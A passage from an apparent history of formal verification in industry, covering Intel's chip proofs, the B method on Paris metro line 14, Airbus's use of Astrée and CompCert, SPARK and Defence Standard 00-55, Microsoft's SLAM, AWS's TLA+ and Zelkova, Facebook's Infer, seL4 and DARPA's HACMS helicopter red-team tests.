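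At first these proofs supplemented conventional tests. Intel went further for the Core i7. Its engineers' 2009 paper on the part of the chip that carries out calculations has a title beginning "Replacing Testing with Formal Verification" (reproduced in a talk by Biere, 2014). Intel later began routinely verifying all of the more than 3,000 basic operations in that part.

### How widely chip designers use formal tools

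Equivalence checking shows that two descriptions of a circuit, such as the designer's code and the detailed layout sent to the factory, behave identically. Nobody has to write a separate specification, because the first description serves as one. Intel eventually ran this check on the whole of every design before manufacture and made it simple enough for any design engineer to use.

Property checking, which includes model checking, has spread less evenly. Hanna said in *Formal Verification Framework and Applications for the Massive Usage at Intel* (2002) that most Pentium and Itanium projects had benefited from Intel's formal tools. Twenty years later, KiranKumar, Seligman and colleagues were still asking in *Making Formal Property Verification Mainstream* (2022) why adoption was so low. Their graphics group at Intel had needed a special campaign to spread the method. If a company with three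 decades of experience had to do this, smaller ones probably found it harder.

### Did the Pentium error cause the change?

Popular accounts often connect the two events. In a Carnegie Mellon profile of Clarke, Bails describes model checking and then tells the story of Intel's recall. Clarke encouraged the connection himself. In *Computer-aided verification*, Clarke and Kurshan (1996) opened their case for the new tools with the Pentium.

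The error can't have started the work, because BDDs appeared in 1986 and SMV by 1990, and Encore used model checking on a commercial design in 1990. Intel was also involved before the recall. In 2008 its research director, Andrew Chien, said in *Researchers Created Model Checking Technique for Hardware and Software Designers* that Intel staff had worked closely with Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis for 15 years, or since about 1993. Limor Fix of Intel titled her chapter in Grumberg and Veith, which grew out of a 2006 symposium, "Fifteen Years of Formal Property Verification in Intel".

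The error probably had more effect on efforts to prove arithmetic correct. AMD's K5 proof came within about a year of the recall and also dealt with division. Intel's production system followed about four years later, and arithmetic became one of its main uses. Before 1994, an executive could have dismissed a wrong digit in a rare division as harmless, as Intel's did. Afterwards, Intel could compare the cost of a proof with the $475 million the error had cost it.

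Even so, rising complexity might have led chip makers to make the same change a few years later. Kurshan, who sold the tools and knew the customers, attributes the change to the cost of testing. The Pentium of 1993 had 3.1 million transistors, compared with 1.2 million in the processor Intel introduced in 1989, and engineers had more states to test with each new generation.

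## Railways and aircraft: regulators that accept proof as evidence

Chip makers had a reason to verify their designs because they paid for their own mistakes. Companies that build airliners and driverless trains have another reason, because they cannot put a system into service until a regulator accepts the evidence that it is safe. Most of that evidence comes from expensive tests. If the regulator accepts a proof in place of some tests, the company may save more on testing than it spends on the proof, so it can profit from the proof even if no customer would pay extra for it.

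The Lockheed C-130J, a military transport aircraft, shows how large the savings can be. Its mission computer software had to reach Level A, the strictest level of the aviation software standard DO-178B. Lockheed wrote the specification as precise tables and the code in SPARK, a language designed for verification. *Dear Sir, Yours faithfully* (Amey, 2004) reports that development cost a quarter of what Lockheed had expected, because Level A testing took less work and engineers hardly ever had to repeat tests after fixing a bug. Amey worked for Praxis, the British company that sold SPARK, and the saving is measured against an estimate that may have been too high. But the explanation is plausible, since engineers who find a bug late in testing have to repeat many of the tests.

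A proof saves money only if engineers plan for it from the start. At Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station, one team designed the reactor protection software and another analysed it afterwards, and the second team had to translate the design documents into mathematics by hand. The analysis lasted from 1989 to 1993, involved more than 80 people at its peak and cost £7 million. Nuclear Electric, which ran the station, attributed the cost largely to the translation.

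### Why Paris turned to proof

RATP, the state-owned Paris transport operator, had a similar experience with SACEM, a computerised system that keeps trains a safe distance apart on the RER A suburban line. The software had more than 60,000 lines of code, and RATP was not sure that tests had covered enough of it. Its engineers worked with the French computer scientist Jean-Raymond Abrial to write a formal model of the finished code. They found about 20 dangerous scenarios and corrected them before the system entered service in 1989, according to *25 years of Formal Methods at RATP* (Bonvoisin, 2017). The opening was a year late, according to *B* (Pelhate, 2001).

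RATP's next project, line 14, would have no drivers to step in if the software failed. The operator chose Abrial's B method, in which engineers write the proof along with the program. The train manufacturer Alstom had built a prototype tool for the method. *The Big Picture* (Lecomte, 2021) reports that RATP, the national railway SNCF and the state transport research institute INRETS spent about €3 million over five years turning the prototype into an industrial product, Atelier B. Line 14's supplier, Matra Transport (later part of Siemens), used the tool to write the safety software.

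### From specification to code in B

A developer using the B method starts with an abstract specification and adds detail in steps called refinements, proving at each step that the new version does only what the previous one allowed. Suppose a track has numbered sections, with one train in section 3 and another ahead of it in section 8. The software must set how far the train in section 3 may go.

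1. The specification allows any limit that leaves only clear track between the train and the limit. The answer could be 3, 4, 5, 6 or 7.
2. A refinement chooses the furthest of these, which is 7. The developer proves that this choice always satisfies the specification.
3. The implementation is a loop that starts at 3 and adds 1 as long as the next section is clear. It stops at 7. The developer proves that the loop always gives the answer required in step 2, using the invariant that all the track up to the current limit is clear.

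Atelier B uses the model to work out the facts that need proof, called proof obligations, and tries to prove them automatically. The developer helps with any it can't prove alone. Another program then translates the implementation into an ordinary programming language, which was Ada for line 14.

The specification in step 1 also has a gap, because software that always answered 3 and never let the train move would satisfy it.

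### The proofs for line 14

Line 14 opened on 15 October 1998 with seven stations, 7.2 kilometres of track and trains as little as 85 seconds apart. In *Formal Methods*, Abrial compares its software with that of a later project, the driverless shuttle at Roissy airport.

| | Line 14 | Roissy shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of B | 115,000 | 183,000 |
| Lines of Ada produced from it | 86,000 | 158,000 |
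| Proof obligations | 27,800 | 43,610 |
| Share proved automatically | 91.9% | 96.7% |
| Work on the remaining proofs | 7.1 person-months | 4.6 person-months |

The last row is an estimate that assumes 15 proofs a day and excludes the time spent writing the models. The shuttle had 84 percent more code than line 14 but needed 35 percent less manual proof, which Abrial credits to a tool that did part of the refinement. Bonvoisin puts line 14's Ada code at 150,000 lines, but Pelhate and Lecomte agree with Abrial's lower figure.

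B covered only the safety-critical third of each system's software. On line 14, this part controlled train movement and door opening. It ran as a single uninterruptible task, repeated every 350 milliseconds. This suited B, which did not deal with timing or with the basic software underneath.

The developers did no unit tests, which check small pieces of a program separately, on the code they wrote in B. They tested only the whole system, and it passed. RATP did not rely on the supplier's proofs alone. Boulanger and Gallardo's *Validation and verification of METEOR safety software* describes how RATP's own team drew up lists of tests to run on the final software. Pelhate says that software written in B cost about as much as conventional software but was safer and of higher quality. On this account, the savings from dropping some of the tests roughly covered the cost of the proofs.

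### The errors that came later

Lecomte reports that nobody had found a bug in line 14's proved software and that it was still at version 1.0 in 2010. Lecomte works for ClearSy, which sells Atelier B, but has been frank about errors in the tool.

The prover relied on more than 2,700 mathematical rules that people had written. In 1995 engineers checked 1,535 of them with a second prover, largely Abrial's work, and found 59 false. They corrected 55 and removed four. When the second prover could not confirm a rule, someone wrote a proof by hand, and about ten people from five companies reviewed it. Even so, engineers have corrected a few tens of rules since 1998. Most were almost right but lacked a condition on when they applied, and engineers often found them when a faulty model passed. In BCS-FACS's *FACS FACTS Issue 2026-1* (2026), Lecomte writes that none of these errors had caused the prover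 to accept a false statement about safety.

In another project, engineers worked out the specification for a train protection program from the wired circuits it was to replace. They proved all of the software, but it could not stop a train precisely at a station because the specification was wrong. Lecomte attributes line 14's success partly to the effort its engineers put into designing the whole system.

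### Where B went next

By 2001 Matra was using B on all its projects, even for parts that did not affect safety. Siemens then used it for New York's Canarsie line (Essamé and Dollé, *B in Large-Scale Projects*, 2006). The French public bodies had paid to make the tool usable, and a private supplier applied what it had learned to projects it sold abroad. ClearSy's *Two decades of industrial exploitation of the B formal method* (2022) reports that B is used for the emergency braking of more than 30 percent of the world's automatic metros.

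In 2001, RATP began replacing its interlockings, the systems that keep trains off conflicting routes. It found B too far from the skills of signalling engineers, and none of the suppliers used B for interlockings, so it turned to model checking instead. Since 2010, it has used similar tools to check suppliers' finished software itself. Outside the railways, B has spread less than its supporters expected.

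### Airbus and Astrée

Aircraft makers must also satisfy a regulator. DO-178B, published in 1992, set out the evidence that regulators usually expected for software. It sorted software into five levels by how much harm a failure could do. At Level A, where a failure could destroy the aircraft, tests had to show that each condition in a decision could change the outcome on its own. A decision with three conditions needs at least four tests, and a large program contains thousands of decisions.

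DO-178B mentioned formal methods only as an alternative that a company had to justify for itself. Airbus justified them for some of the software on the A380, where it replaced unit tests with proofs.

Airbus also used Astrée, a static analyser that Patrick Cousot's group at the École normale supérieure in Paris began developing in 2001. Astrée checks for run-time errors such as division by zero and numbers too large for the computer to store. It calculates with ranges instead of single values. If x is between 0 and 10, then x + 5 is between 5 and 15, so dividing by x + 5 can never be a division by zero.

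Ranges can also cause false alarms. If an analyser tracks only that x is between 0 and 10, it may calculate that x − x is between −10 and 10, although the answer is always 0. It would then warn that dividing by x − x + 1 could be a division by zero, although the divisor is always 1. Astrée is designed never to miss an error of the kinds it covers, so its developers had to find ways to rule out false alarms. They concentrated on flight-control programs, which have a regular structure, and added special treatment for common calculations such as the filters that smooth sensor readings.

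In 2003 Astrée analysed the 132,000 lines of C in the Airbus A340's main flight-control program. In 80 minutes, and with no false alarms, it proved that the program had no run-time errors. The proof did not show that the program would steer the aircraft correctly.

### DO-333 and CompCert

DO-178C replaced DO-178B in December 2011. One of its supplements, DO-333, sets out which testing goals a company can meet with formal methods instead. The notation must have an exact mathematical meaning, and the method must never report that a property holds when it might not. The company must justify every assumption and still run some tests on the aircraft's actual computer.

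If the proof is about source code, the company must also show that the compiler preserved the proven property. Airbus had traditionally switched off the compiler's optimisations, which speed up a program by rearranging it, so that engineers could match the machine code to the source.

CompCert, a C compiler that Xavier Leroy began developing at INRIA in 2005, can avoid this problem. Leroy and colleagues used a proof assistant to show that the machine code does only what the source program allows, even after optimisation. When engineers tried CompCert on Airbus flight-control software, the estimated worst-case running time fell by about 12 percent.

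Independent tests support CompCert's proof. In 2011 researchers at the University of Utah tested many C compilers with randomly generated programs and reported more than 325 bugs. The few bugs they found in CompCert were all in parts that the proof did not cover.

### Defence Standard 00-55

Britain's Ministry of Defence tried to require proof, which DO-333 only permits. In April 1989 a minister told Parliament that consultation would settle how far a new standard, 00-55, would make formal methods mandatory (Hansard 1989). The draft came out the next month and required formal specification and verification of all safety-critical software in defence equipment. Several defence companies tried to have it withdrawn. Amey recalls that at the launch of the interim standard, industry representatives "queued up to explain that it wouldn't work" but offered no other way to improve software.

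The ministry issued the interim version in 1991 anyway and applied it to SHOLIS, a system that tells a ship's crew whether a helicopter can land safely in the current wind and sea. Praxis specified the system formally, wrote it in SPARK and proved that the code matched the specification. According to Amey, proof found more errors per hour of work than unit testing did, and users reported no errors in sea trials or early service. Acceptance tests revealed a few problems in areas that the formal model did not cover, such as whether the system would keep working while someone replaced a circuit board.

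SHOLIS shows that a specialist could meet the standard, but not that an ordinary defence contractor could. The full 1997 version still required formal methods. *Re-Issuing Def Stan 00-55* (Jolliffe, 2014) reports that the ministry declared the standard obsolete on 29 April 2005. Suppliers could then choose their own methods if they made a convincing case that the product was safe, which made it easier to use commercial components.

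The new freedom left suppliers with too little guidance, and 00-55 remained one of the most downloaded defence standards. The ministry eventually reissued it without the old requirement. GlobalSpec's *Requirements for Safety of Programmable Elements (PE) in Defence Systems* (2021) describes the latest version as aiming to be "technology agnostic".

### How SPARK outlived the rule

SPARK did not depend on 00-55 for its customers. The language is a version of Ada without the features that make programs hard to analyse. Bernard Carré and Trevor Jennings defined it in 1987, after research at the University of Southampton. Lockheed used it to meet an aviation standard that did not require proof.

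Proof in SPARK also became much faster. The original SHOLIS proofs took weeks of computing and left 2,200 conditions for people to deal with. Grazebrook (2016), in *systemsafety Digest, Vol 44, Issue 32*, quotes a later paper in which a 2013 computer repeated the work in 11 minutes and left 440 conditions. Grazebrook, an Airbus engineer, objects that this does not measure how much useful software people can produce for the same effort. Still, the amount of manual proof has certainly fallen. Chapman (2015), in *systemsafety Digest, Vol 34, Issue 16*, describes a project in which the prover handled 98.8 percent of 152,927 conditions unaided and another 1.1 percent with extra rules from the engineers, which left 200 for people to review.

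SPARK had less success with a security customer. The NSA asked Praxis to build Tokeneer, an experimental system for controlling access to a secure room, to show that formal methods were practical. The agency found no faults and said it had never seen such a productive team, but it bought no SPARK tools and commissioned no further projects.

### Why safety rules worked better than security grades

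The Orange Book also tied proof to official approval, but few customers bought its most secure products. Proof suited railways and aircraft better. Only a few companies build driverless metros or large airliners, so engineers who learn a method on one contract can use it on the next. The products also last long enough to justify the work. RATP considered it a drawback of one computerised interlocking that the computers would last no more than 20 years, whereas a security product could be out of date before its evaluation ended. The main safety requirements also change little. For example, trains must always keep apart, whatever else the operator adds.

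An airline cannot choose to fly an uncertified airliner, whereas buyers of secure computers could waive their own requirements. French rules have required an independent safety assessment of new urban rail systems since 2002.

The history of Defence Standard 00-55 suggests that this last condition matters a lot. Military equipment also comes from few suppliers and stays in service for decades, but the ministry both bought the equipment and wrote the rule, so it could drop the rule when it became inconvenient. However, the standard also differed in prescribing a method, and we can't tell from its history which difference was decisive.

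Companies have resisted such prescriptions elsewhere. The European railway software standard, EN 50128, "highly recommends" formal methods for the two most demanding safety levels but does not require them. Large European companies have repeatedly blocked attempts to make formal methods mandatory in IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics. Before Britain's air traffic control provider ordered iFACTS, a control system written in SPARK, someone at a meeting objected even to voluntary proof, because once the regulator had seen such strong evidence, it might always ask for it.

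## Checking tools in the daily work of software companies

Most software companies have no safety regulator, so a proof can't save them the cost of certification tests. According to the National Academies, industry made little use of formal verification in the 1990s because it added to development costs, it required difficult mathematics, and the tools were poor. Microsoft, Amazon and Facebook (now Meta) reduced all three problems with tools that check only for particular kinds of fault and that programmers can use without writing proofs.

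### Microsoft's driver problem

A device driver is a program that lets an operating system use hardware such as a printer. In *SLAM and Static Driver Verifier*, Ball, Cook and colleagues (2004) explain that most Windows drivers run inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, so a faulty driver can crash the whole computer. Users blamed Windows, even when another company had written the driver. Driver writers had to follow the rules of an interface with more than 800 functions. Microsoft's testing tools and certification scheme had not stopped the crashes.

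Drivers suited automatic checking because they were fairly small and shared an interface. Microsoft could write a rule once and check it on thousands of drivers. Under one such rule, a driver must alternate between acquiring and releasing a lock. Locks stop two parts of a system from changing the same data at once.

In early 2000 Thomas Ball, a specialist in program analysis, and Sriram Rajamani, who had worked on checking hardware, started the SLAM project at Microsoft's research laboratory. SLAM turns a driver into a simpler model with the same branches, loops and calls, but keeps only a few yes-or-no facts about the data. Suppose a driver contains these lines, and x doesn't change between them:

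```
if x > 0:  acquire the lock
copy the data
if x > 0:  release the lock
```

1. SLAM begins with one fact, whether the driver holds the lock. The model ignores x, so each "if" could go either way.
2. The model checker finds a path that skips the first line but follows the third, which releases a lock the driver never acquired.
3. SLAM compares this path with the real code. The path needs x to be above 0 at the third line but not at the first, so it is impossible and the alarm is false.
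4. SLAM adds the fact "x > 0" to the model and checks again. The driver now either acquires and releases the lock or does neither, so it obeys the rule.

Every path through the driver also exists in the model, so if no path in the model breaks the rule, none in the driver does. SLAM may keep refining the model of some programs forever, but *A Decade of Software Model Checking with SLAM* (Ball, Levin and Rajamani, 2011) reports that it reached a definite answer more than 96 percent of the time on large classes of drivers.

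### Static Driver Verifier

In March 2001 SLAM found its first real bug, in a floppy disk driver. A Windows manager had supplied the bug as a test. But only a few experts could use the tool, so the Windows division hired two formal verification specialists, Byron Cook and Vladimir Levin, in 2002. They soon found that the prototype failed on certain rules and had some incomplete parts. The new team's manager made everyone agree on criteria for success, including a limit of one false alarm in every four reports.

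The finished product, Static Driver Verifier, needed only the files that programmers already used to build their drivers. When Microsoft let outside developers try it at a conference in November 2003, almost all of them found at least one bug in their own code.

During work on Windows 7, the verifier found 270 real bugs in 140 drivers, even though Microsoft ran it after all its other tools. Between 90 and 98 percent of its alarms were real, depending on the type of driver. Software engineers and interns with no background in formal verification wrote or revised about 150 of the 210 rules in that version, although a senior manager had once said that writing the rules took a doctorate.

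These results come from Microsoft's own drivers and the samples it gave to other companies. The team had been most concerned about drivers written elsewhere, but it had no reliable figures for them. The verifier clearly found bugs that other tools missed, but the figures can't show how many crashes it prevented.

Microsoft also made some of its use compulsory. According to the company's *SDV Deprecation Announcement*, it had required results from the verifier, a simpler analyser or both before certifying drivers for Windows Server. The announcement also ended support for the verifier, which Microsoft left out of the driver kit for Windows 24H2. Its replacement, CodeQL, searches code as if it were a database. Microsoft explained that CodeQL works on more kinds of project and lets developers write their own queries. Several driver developers replied that the old tools had become unreliable,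 and one blamed years of neglect.

### Rare failures at Amazon

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out storage and computing. Its storage services keep copies of customers' data on many machines, any of which can fail. The services handle more than a million requests per second, so even very unlikely combinations of failures happen. *Use of Formal Methods at Amazon Web Services* (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, 2014) describes how engineers began looking for such problems by describing designs in TLA+, a mathematical language, and running a model checker on the descriptions.

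Chris Newcombe, an AWS engineer, had assumed that formal methods worked only on tiny problems. He changed his mind after reading a paper in which Pamela Zave used a modelling language to find serious bugs in a well-known distributed system from MIT. His colleagues did not make time for the idea until Amazon built DynamoDB, a database launched in January 2012.

Tim Rath, who designed DynamoDB's system for copying data, had already tested it with simulated network failures and written informal proofs. He then learned TLA+ and used it to describe the design in a couple of weeks. The model checker, running on ten machines, found a way for the database to lose data. The shortest sequence leading to the loss had 35 steps, whereas the printer error described earlier took four. Reviews and tests had missed the DynamoDB flaw, and Rath was convinced that more reviews and tests would not have found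 it.

Another engineer started with an algorithm whose known bug had taken months of testing to find. He spent two weeks learning TLA+ and describing the algorithm in it, and the model checker found the bug in seconds. It then showed that the fix his team had already reviewed didn't work.

Newcombe presented TLA+ to other engineers as a way of "debugging designs". According to *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (2015), he and his colleagues at first avoided the words "formal", "verification" and "proof" because engineers associated them with impractical methods. By 2015, seven teams had used TLA+ on ten large systems, and engineers at every level had got useful results within two to three weeks.

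The early users may have been unusually keen. *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*, a later account by Brooker and Desai, reports that many engineers struggled with TLA+ as its use spread, because it looks more like mathematics than programming. AWS therefore adopted P, a language in which engineers describe a system as components that send messages to one another. The team behind S3, Amazon's main storage service, used P when it changed the service so that customers would always read the latest version of their data. P exposed several design errors early in that project.

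Checking a design in either language does not show that the finished program follows it. When engineers asked how they could know that it did, the 2015 article's answer was "we do not know". In 2023 AWS built PObserve, which reads the logs of a running system and checks whether the recorded events fit the P model. This gives some evidence that the program follows the design, but only for events that have already happened.

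### Asking a solver about an access policy

AWS also offers automated reasoning to its customers. A customer controls access to stored files with a policy, a list of statements that allow or deny requests. A request succeeds only if at least one statement allows it and none denies it. AWS's *Access Control Verification for Everyone* (2020) gives an example with two statements:

- Allow account 11112222333 to read any file in my-bucket.
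- Deny everyone any action on files in my-bucket unless the request comes from the private network vpc-abc.

Suppose the owner wants to know whether this policy lets anyone read a file from outside vpc-abc. A tool called Zelkova, which Backes, Bolignano and colleagues describe in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, turns such questions into formulas. It passes them to SMT solvers, which extend the SAT solvers used in chip design to handle text and numbers. In simplified form, the solver must find a request that makes all three of these lines true:

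```
account = 11112222333  and  action = read  and  file is in my-bucket
not (file is in my-bucket  and  network ≠ vpc-abc)
network ≠ vpc-abc
```

The first line requires the file to be in my-bucket, and the third requires the request to come from outside vpc-abc. Together they contradict the second line, so no such request exists. This result holds for every possible file and network.

Suppose someone edits the second statement so that it protects only the folder my-bucket/private. The solver would find a request that gets through, such as one for my-bucket/report from the same account on another network. An owner who tested only the private files would miss it.

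Customers still had to know what to ask, and they needed considerable technical skill to put their requirements into Zelkova's terms, as Rungta explains in *Enabling Provable Security at Scale*. In 2019 AWS launched IAM Access Analyzer, which identifies who outside the customer's organisation has access and prompts the customer to confirm whether that access is intended. Another feature, Block Public Access, uses Zelkova to stop customers from accidentally making their files public. *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control* (D'Antoni, 2024) explains that AWS had to define "public" precisely enough for a solver without asking customers for more information.

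Whalen reports in *SAT and SMT Solving at Cloud Scale* that AWS uses solvers more than a billion times a day. This figure includes checks of networks, code and hardware as well as policies. It counts solver queries, so it doesn't show how many mistakes they prevented.

### Infer and the timing of bug reports

Facebook's phone apps were crashing. The company could fix its website within hours, but a fix to an app helped only the people who downloaded the new version. In 2013 Facebook bought Monoidics, a start-up that grew out of university research on program analysis, and adapted Infer, the start-up's analyser.

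Infer works out a precondition and postcondition for each procedure, then uses them wherever other code calls that procedure. For example, it found that a procedure in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, sometimes returned a null pointer, and that other code in the library used the pointer without checking it. The complete path to the error had 61 steps. Because Infer analyses procedures separately, it doesn't have to repeat the whole analysis when a programmer changes one of them.

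*Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook*, by Distefano, Fähndrich and colleagues, describes how Infer failed at first. It ran every night on the whole Android app, and the team assigned 20 to 30 of the reported bugs to the programmers who seemed best placed to fix them. The team believed fewer than 20 percent of the reports were false alarms, but the programmers fixed almost none of the bugs.

The team then ran the same analysis on each proposed change and posted the results as comments during code review, when colleagues check a change before it joins the main program. Programmers now fixed more than 70 percent of the reported bugs. They explained that they were already thinking about the code during review, while fixing an old bug meant interrupting other work. It was also clear that the author of a change should fix its bugs, whereas the person responsible for an old bug might have left the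 company.

| Tool | How engineers received the reports | Share acted on |
|---|---|---|
| Infer, first version | A list from a nightly run | Almost none |
| Infer, same analysis | Comments during code review | Over 70% |
| RacerD, Infer's check for conflicts between parallel tasks | Mainly comments during code review | About 50% |
| Zoncolan, a separate security tool | Code review and a list for security engineers | About 80% |

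The comparison between the first two rows was not a controlled experiment. The first trial involved few bugs, in code that people were already using, so programmers may have had good reason to think they were harmless. Still, the difference is so large that timing probably explains much of it. By 2019 programmers had fixed more than 100,000 problems that Infer reported.

### The people who carried the methods

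Several people who worked on SLAM later helped build tools at other companies. Cook moved from the Windows division to Microsoft's research lab in Cambridge, and then to Amazon, where he worked on Zelkova and became a vice president. Rajamani and Ankush Desai helped write the 2013 paper that introduced P, and Desai later worked on correctness at AWS. At Microsoft, Manuel Fähndrich pieced together the rules for how drivers should handle requests, which helped SLAM find five previously unknown bugs. He later worked on static analysis at Facebook.

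Cristiano Calcagno, Dino Distefano and Peter O'Hearn developed Infer's method in universities and later joined Facebook through a start-up. According to a case study for REF, Britain's assessment of university research, Infer's core is a faithful version of their published work.

Ball and colleagues concluded from the SLAM project that transferring a technology often requires transferring expertise too. But Amazon's use of TLA+ began with an engineer who learned it from published papers. Specialists therefore seem to matter more for building a new tool than for using one that already works.

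### What clients pay for

Companies without their own specialists can hire a firm such as Galois to carry out formal methods projects. *What Works (and Doesn't) Selling Formal Methods*, by a Galois employee, reports that most of the firm's sales calls end without a project. A client typically asks what a certain sum would buy, and the answer is a few definitions. When Galois proposes a project that takes four times as long and costs eight times as much, most clients don't call back. A proof may be worth little until it is finished, while a few days of testing will usually find some bugs.

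Clients also care less about correctness than Galois expected. One maker of high-assurance systems saw no value in a better way to prevent bugs, because reliability didn't affect its sales. It was interested in cheaper compliance testing, because it couldn't sell its product without passing those tests. Honeywell's marketing staff had reached a similar conclusion about the Orange Book's highest rating.

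Even a satisfied client may misunderstand what it has bought. Galois listed 30 to 40 caveats to its proofs about Amazon's encryption library. In its experience, such caveats disappear as engineers explain a result to executives and executives explain it to the publicity department, until the company believes that its system has no bugs. Galois advises clients to try cheap methods such as code review and testing before formal verification.

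Static Driver Verifier, TLA+ and Infer avoided much of this difficulty because they could find a bug within minutes or weeks. Microsoft and Facebook also spread the cost of building a tool over huge amounts of code, which few of Galois' clients could do.

### The case against partial checks

Early researchers in program verification wanted to prove programs completely correct, and these tools fall far short of that. SLAM could not handle programs with hundreds of thousands of lines, or faults that depend on several tasks running at once. Amazon's engineers missed a bug in a lock manager because they had not used the model checker to test whether the system would always make progress. Facebook's team set out to prove that code had no conflicts between parallel tasks, but dropped that aim when the Android engineers needed help sooner. Unlike the developers of Astrée, the analyser Airbus used,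 RacerD's designers accepted missing some errors to reduce false alarms.

A purist can fairly object that a tool that misses errors offers no guarantee, and that its users may trust it as if it did. Boyer and Moore made a similar complaint in 1985 about systems whose design was verified but whose code was not. The objection is strongest in security, where an attacker needs only one remaining bug.

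Defenders reply that the realistic alternative is usually no proof at all. In The Cognitive Revolution's *The Great Security Update*, Cook prefers choosing the properties that matter to proving everything about a system. Kathleen Fisher, who ran the military's HACMS project, compares current software to a house with its doors and windows open. She thinks even weak guarantees are useful, since the first task is to close and lock the doors.

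Facebook's figures support the defenders of partial checking. Zoncolan checks more than 100 million lines of code in under 30 minutes and found 43.3 percent of the severe security bugs that the company detected, more than either human reviewers or outside bug hunters. The company knew of only about 11 bugs that Zoncolan should have caught but missed, though nobody can count the undiscovered ones. At the prices Galois describes, no one could have proved that much code correct while it kept changing, so partial checking almost certainly removed more faults than complete proof would have for the same money.

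That argument is weaker for a small piece of code that everything else depends on. Brooker and Desai consider proof worth a significant investment for the parts of AWS that control who may do what and that keep customers' virtual machines separate.

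## Small proved components and the falling price of proof

A fault in an operating system's kernel can expose every program that runs on it. If the kernel isolates programs from one another, proving that it works protects far more code than the proof covers. Schell's 1972 plan for a security kernel rested on this reasoning, but none of the kernel projects of the 1970s finished proving its code correct.

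The tools have improved a lot since then. Fisher and colleagues cite an experiment that ran old and new SAT solvers on the same computer and problems. The best solver of 2002 took about 1,000 seconds to solve 80 of them, and the best of 2011 took 40 seconds. Researchers have since proved several kinds of small components that much other software depends on, including kernels, compilers, file systems and cipher code.

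### seL4

seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel that keeps only the jobs that need full control of the hardware, such as dividing up memory and passing messages between programs. Device drivers run outside it as ordinary programs. A program can use a piece of memory or a message channel only if it holds a capability, a token that identifies the object and lists what the holder may do with it. The kernel manages these tokens, so a program can't give itself more access.

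The project belonged to NICTA, a research institute funded by the Australian government. According to the seL4 Foundation's *History*, Gernot Heiser, Kevin Elphinstone and Gerwin Klein started it in 2004, aiming for a proved kernel at most 10 percent slower than the fastest of its kind. They used the proof assistant Isabelle, which lets a user write "sorry" in place of a missing proof and carry on. The team stated hundreds of theorems this way so that its members could prove them in parallel. It replaced the last "sorry" with a proof on 29 July 2009.

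Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, describe three versions of the kernel:

1. The abstract specification defines what each request to the kernel does. When the kernel has to choose which program to run next, for example, this version allows any program that is ready.
2. The executable specification adds data structures and algorithms, including the rule for making that choice. The team generated it from a prototype in the programming language Haskell.
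3. The C code, which is 8,700 lines long, is the kernel that actually runs. The team wrote it by hand to make it fast.

The proof shows that the C code does only what the executable specification allows, and that the executable specification allows only what the abstract specification does. Both steps are refinements, as in the B method. If the proof's assumptions hold, no program, however faulty or hostile, can make the kernel crash, loop forever or follow a null pointer.

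The 2009 proof of the seL4 kernel covered 7,500 lines of C, according to *Proof Statistics*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4. The team assumed that the compiler, the hardware, 600 lines of assembly code and 1,200 lines of start-up code were correct. Researchers later proved that the machine code matches the C, so users no longer have to trust the compiler. They also proved that a suitably configured kernel stops programs from reading or changing one another's data without permission. These proofs don't rule out leaks through timing.

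Testing and early use had revealed 16 bugs in the C code before the team began proving it in earnest, and the proof revealed another 144. Many were simple mistakes. For example, the interrupt controller returns 255 when no device needs attention, but in one place the code checked for zero.

UCLA's researchers had simplified their kernel so much for verification that it ran about ten times slower, but seL4 stayed fast. It passed a message in 224 processor cycles, compared with 206 for a similar kernel with hand-tuned assembly code. The proof did not yet cover the fast version of this operation in 2009, but the team later proved a version that took 227 cycles.

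seL4 became open source in July 2014. Its users now include the makers of a voice system for air traffic and maritime controllers and of an operating system for connected devices, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 is used across a wide range of sectors*. UNSW's *Trustworthy Systems* adds AltaCrypt, a secure communications device that several defence forces use. The Chinese car maker NIO has put a system based on seL4 in its ONVO L60. These are real products, but they are specialised ones, and the lists come from organisations with an interest in promoting the kernel.

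### Attacking a helicopter

DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme, or HACMS, tested whether proved components could protect a vehicle that also ran ordinary software. Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM* gives the aircraft team's budget as $18 million over four and a half years. The team included Rockwell Collins, Boeing, Galois, the University of Minnesota and the seL4 researchers. The team developed its methods on a small quadcopter whose code was public. Boeing then applied them to the Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without pilots.

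A "Red Team" of professional attackers tested the vehicles at the start and after each of three 18-month phases. The team had the source code and design documents, and six weeks to find a way in. At the start, it could make the quadcopter ignore its operator, and could then crash the operator's computer and take control of the quadcopter. It could also have crashed the Little Bird or sent it anywhere.

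In the first phase, the researchers replaced most of the quadcopter's software with about 80,000 lines of what they called high-assurance code. Much of it came from Ivory, a language designed to prevent memory errors. They proved that the new software was free of memory errors and rejected any command that was malformed or lacked the right credentials. The seL4 team had proved that its kernel did everything it should, but the researchers did not prove this for all 80,000 lines. With the new software in place, the Red Team could not break into the quadcopter.

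Boeing couldn't replace everything on the Little Bird, so its engineers rearranged the software on the mission computer, which talks to the ground and directs the flight computer. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes the process:

1. The engineers ran the existing software inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer, on top of seL4. This did not improve security, but it made the next step possible.
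2. They divided the software among several virtual machines and allowed only a few kinds of message between them.
3. They rewrote the software for communication, encryption and mission management to run directly on seL4. The camera software stayed in a virtual machine running Linux.
4. They worked out what an attacker who controlled each part could do to the rest.

The researchers expected that attackers could break into the camera software, so they gave the Red Team full control of it. Kathleen Fisher, who started the programme, told Big Think that after six weeks the attackers could do no more than crash their own process, which the helicopter then restarted. In February 2017 the researchers repeated the test in flight with a safety pilot aboard. They attacked the mission computer with malicious camera software and a virus from a USB stick, but the helicopter stayed on course.

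The Anderson panel warned in 1972 that a failed break-in usually proves little. The HACMS result is stronger evidence than most because the Red Team had broken into the original helicopter and started the later test already inside the new one's software. The seL4 proof also explains why the attackers could not get out.

Still, DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* (2025) goes too far in claiming that the attackers were "mathematically guaranteed" to stay in the camera software. The argument connecting the kernel's proof to the safety of the whole helicopter was partly informal. The tests also excluded radio jamming and physical attacks.

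### What the contractors kept

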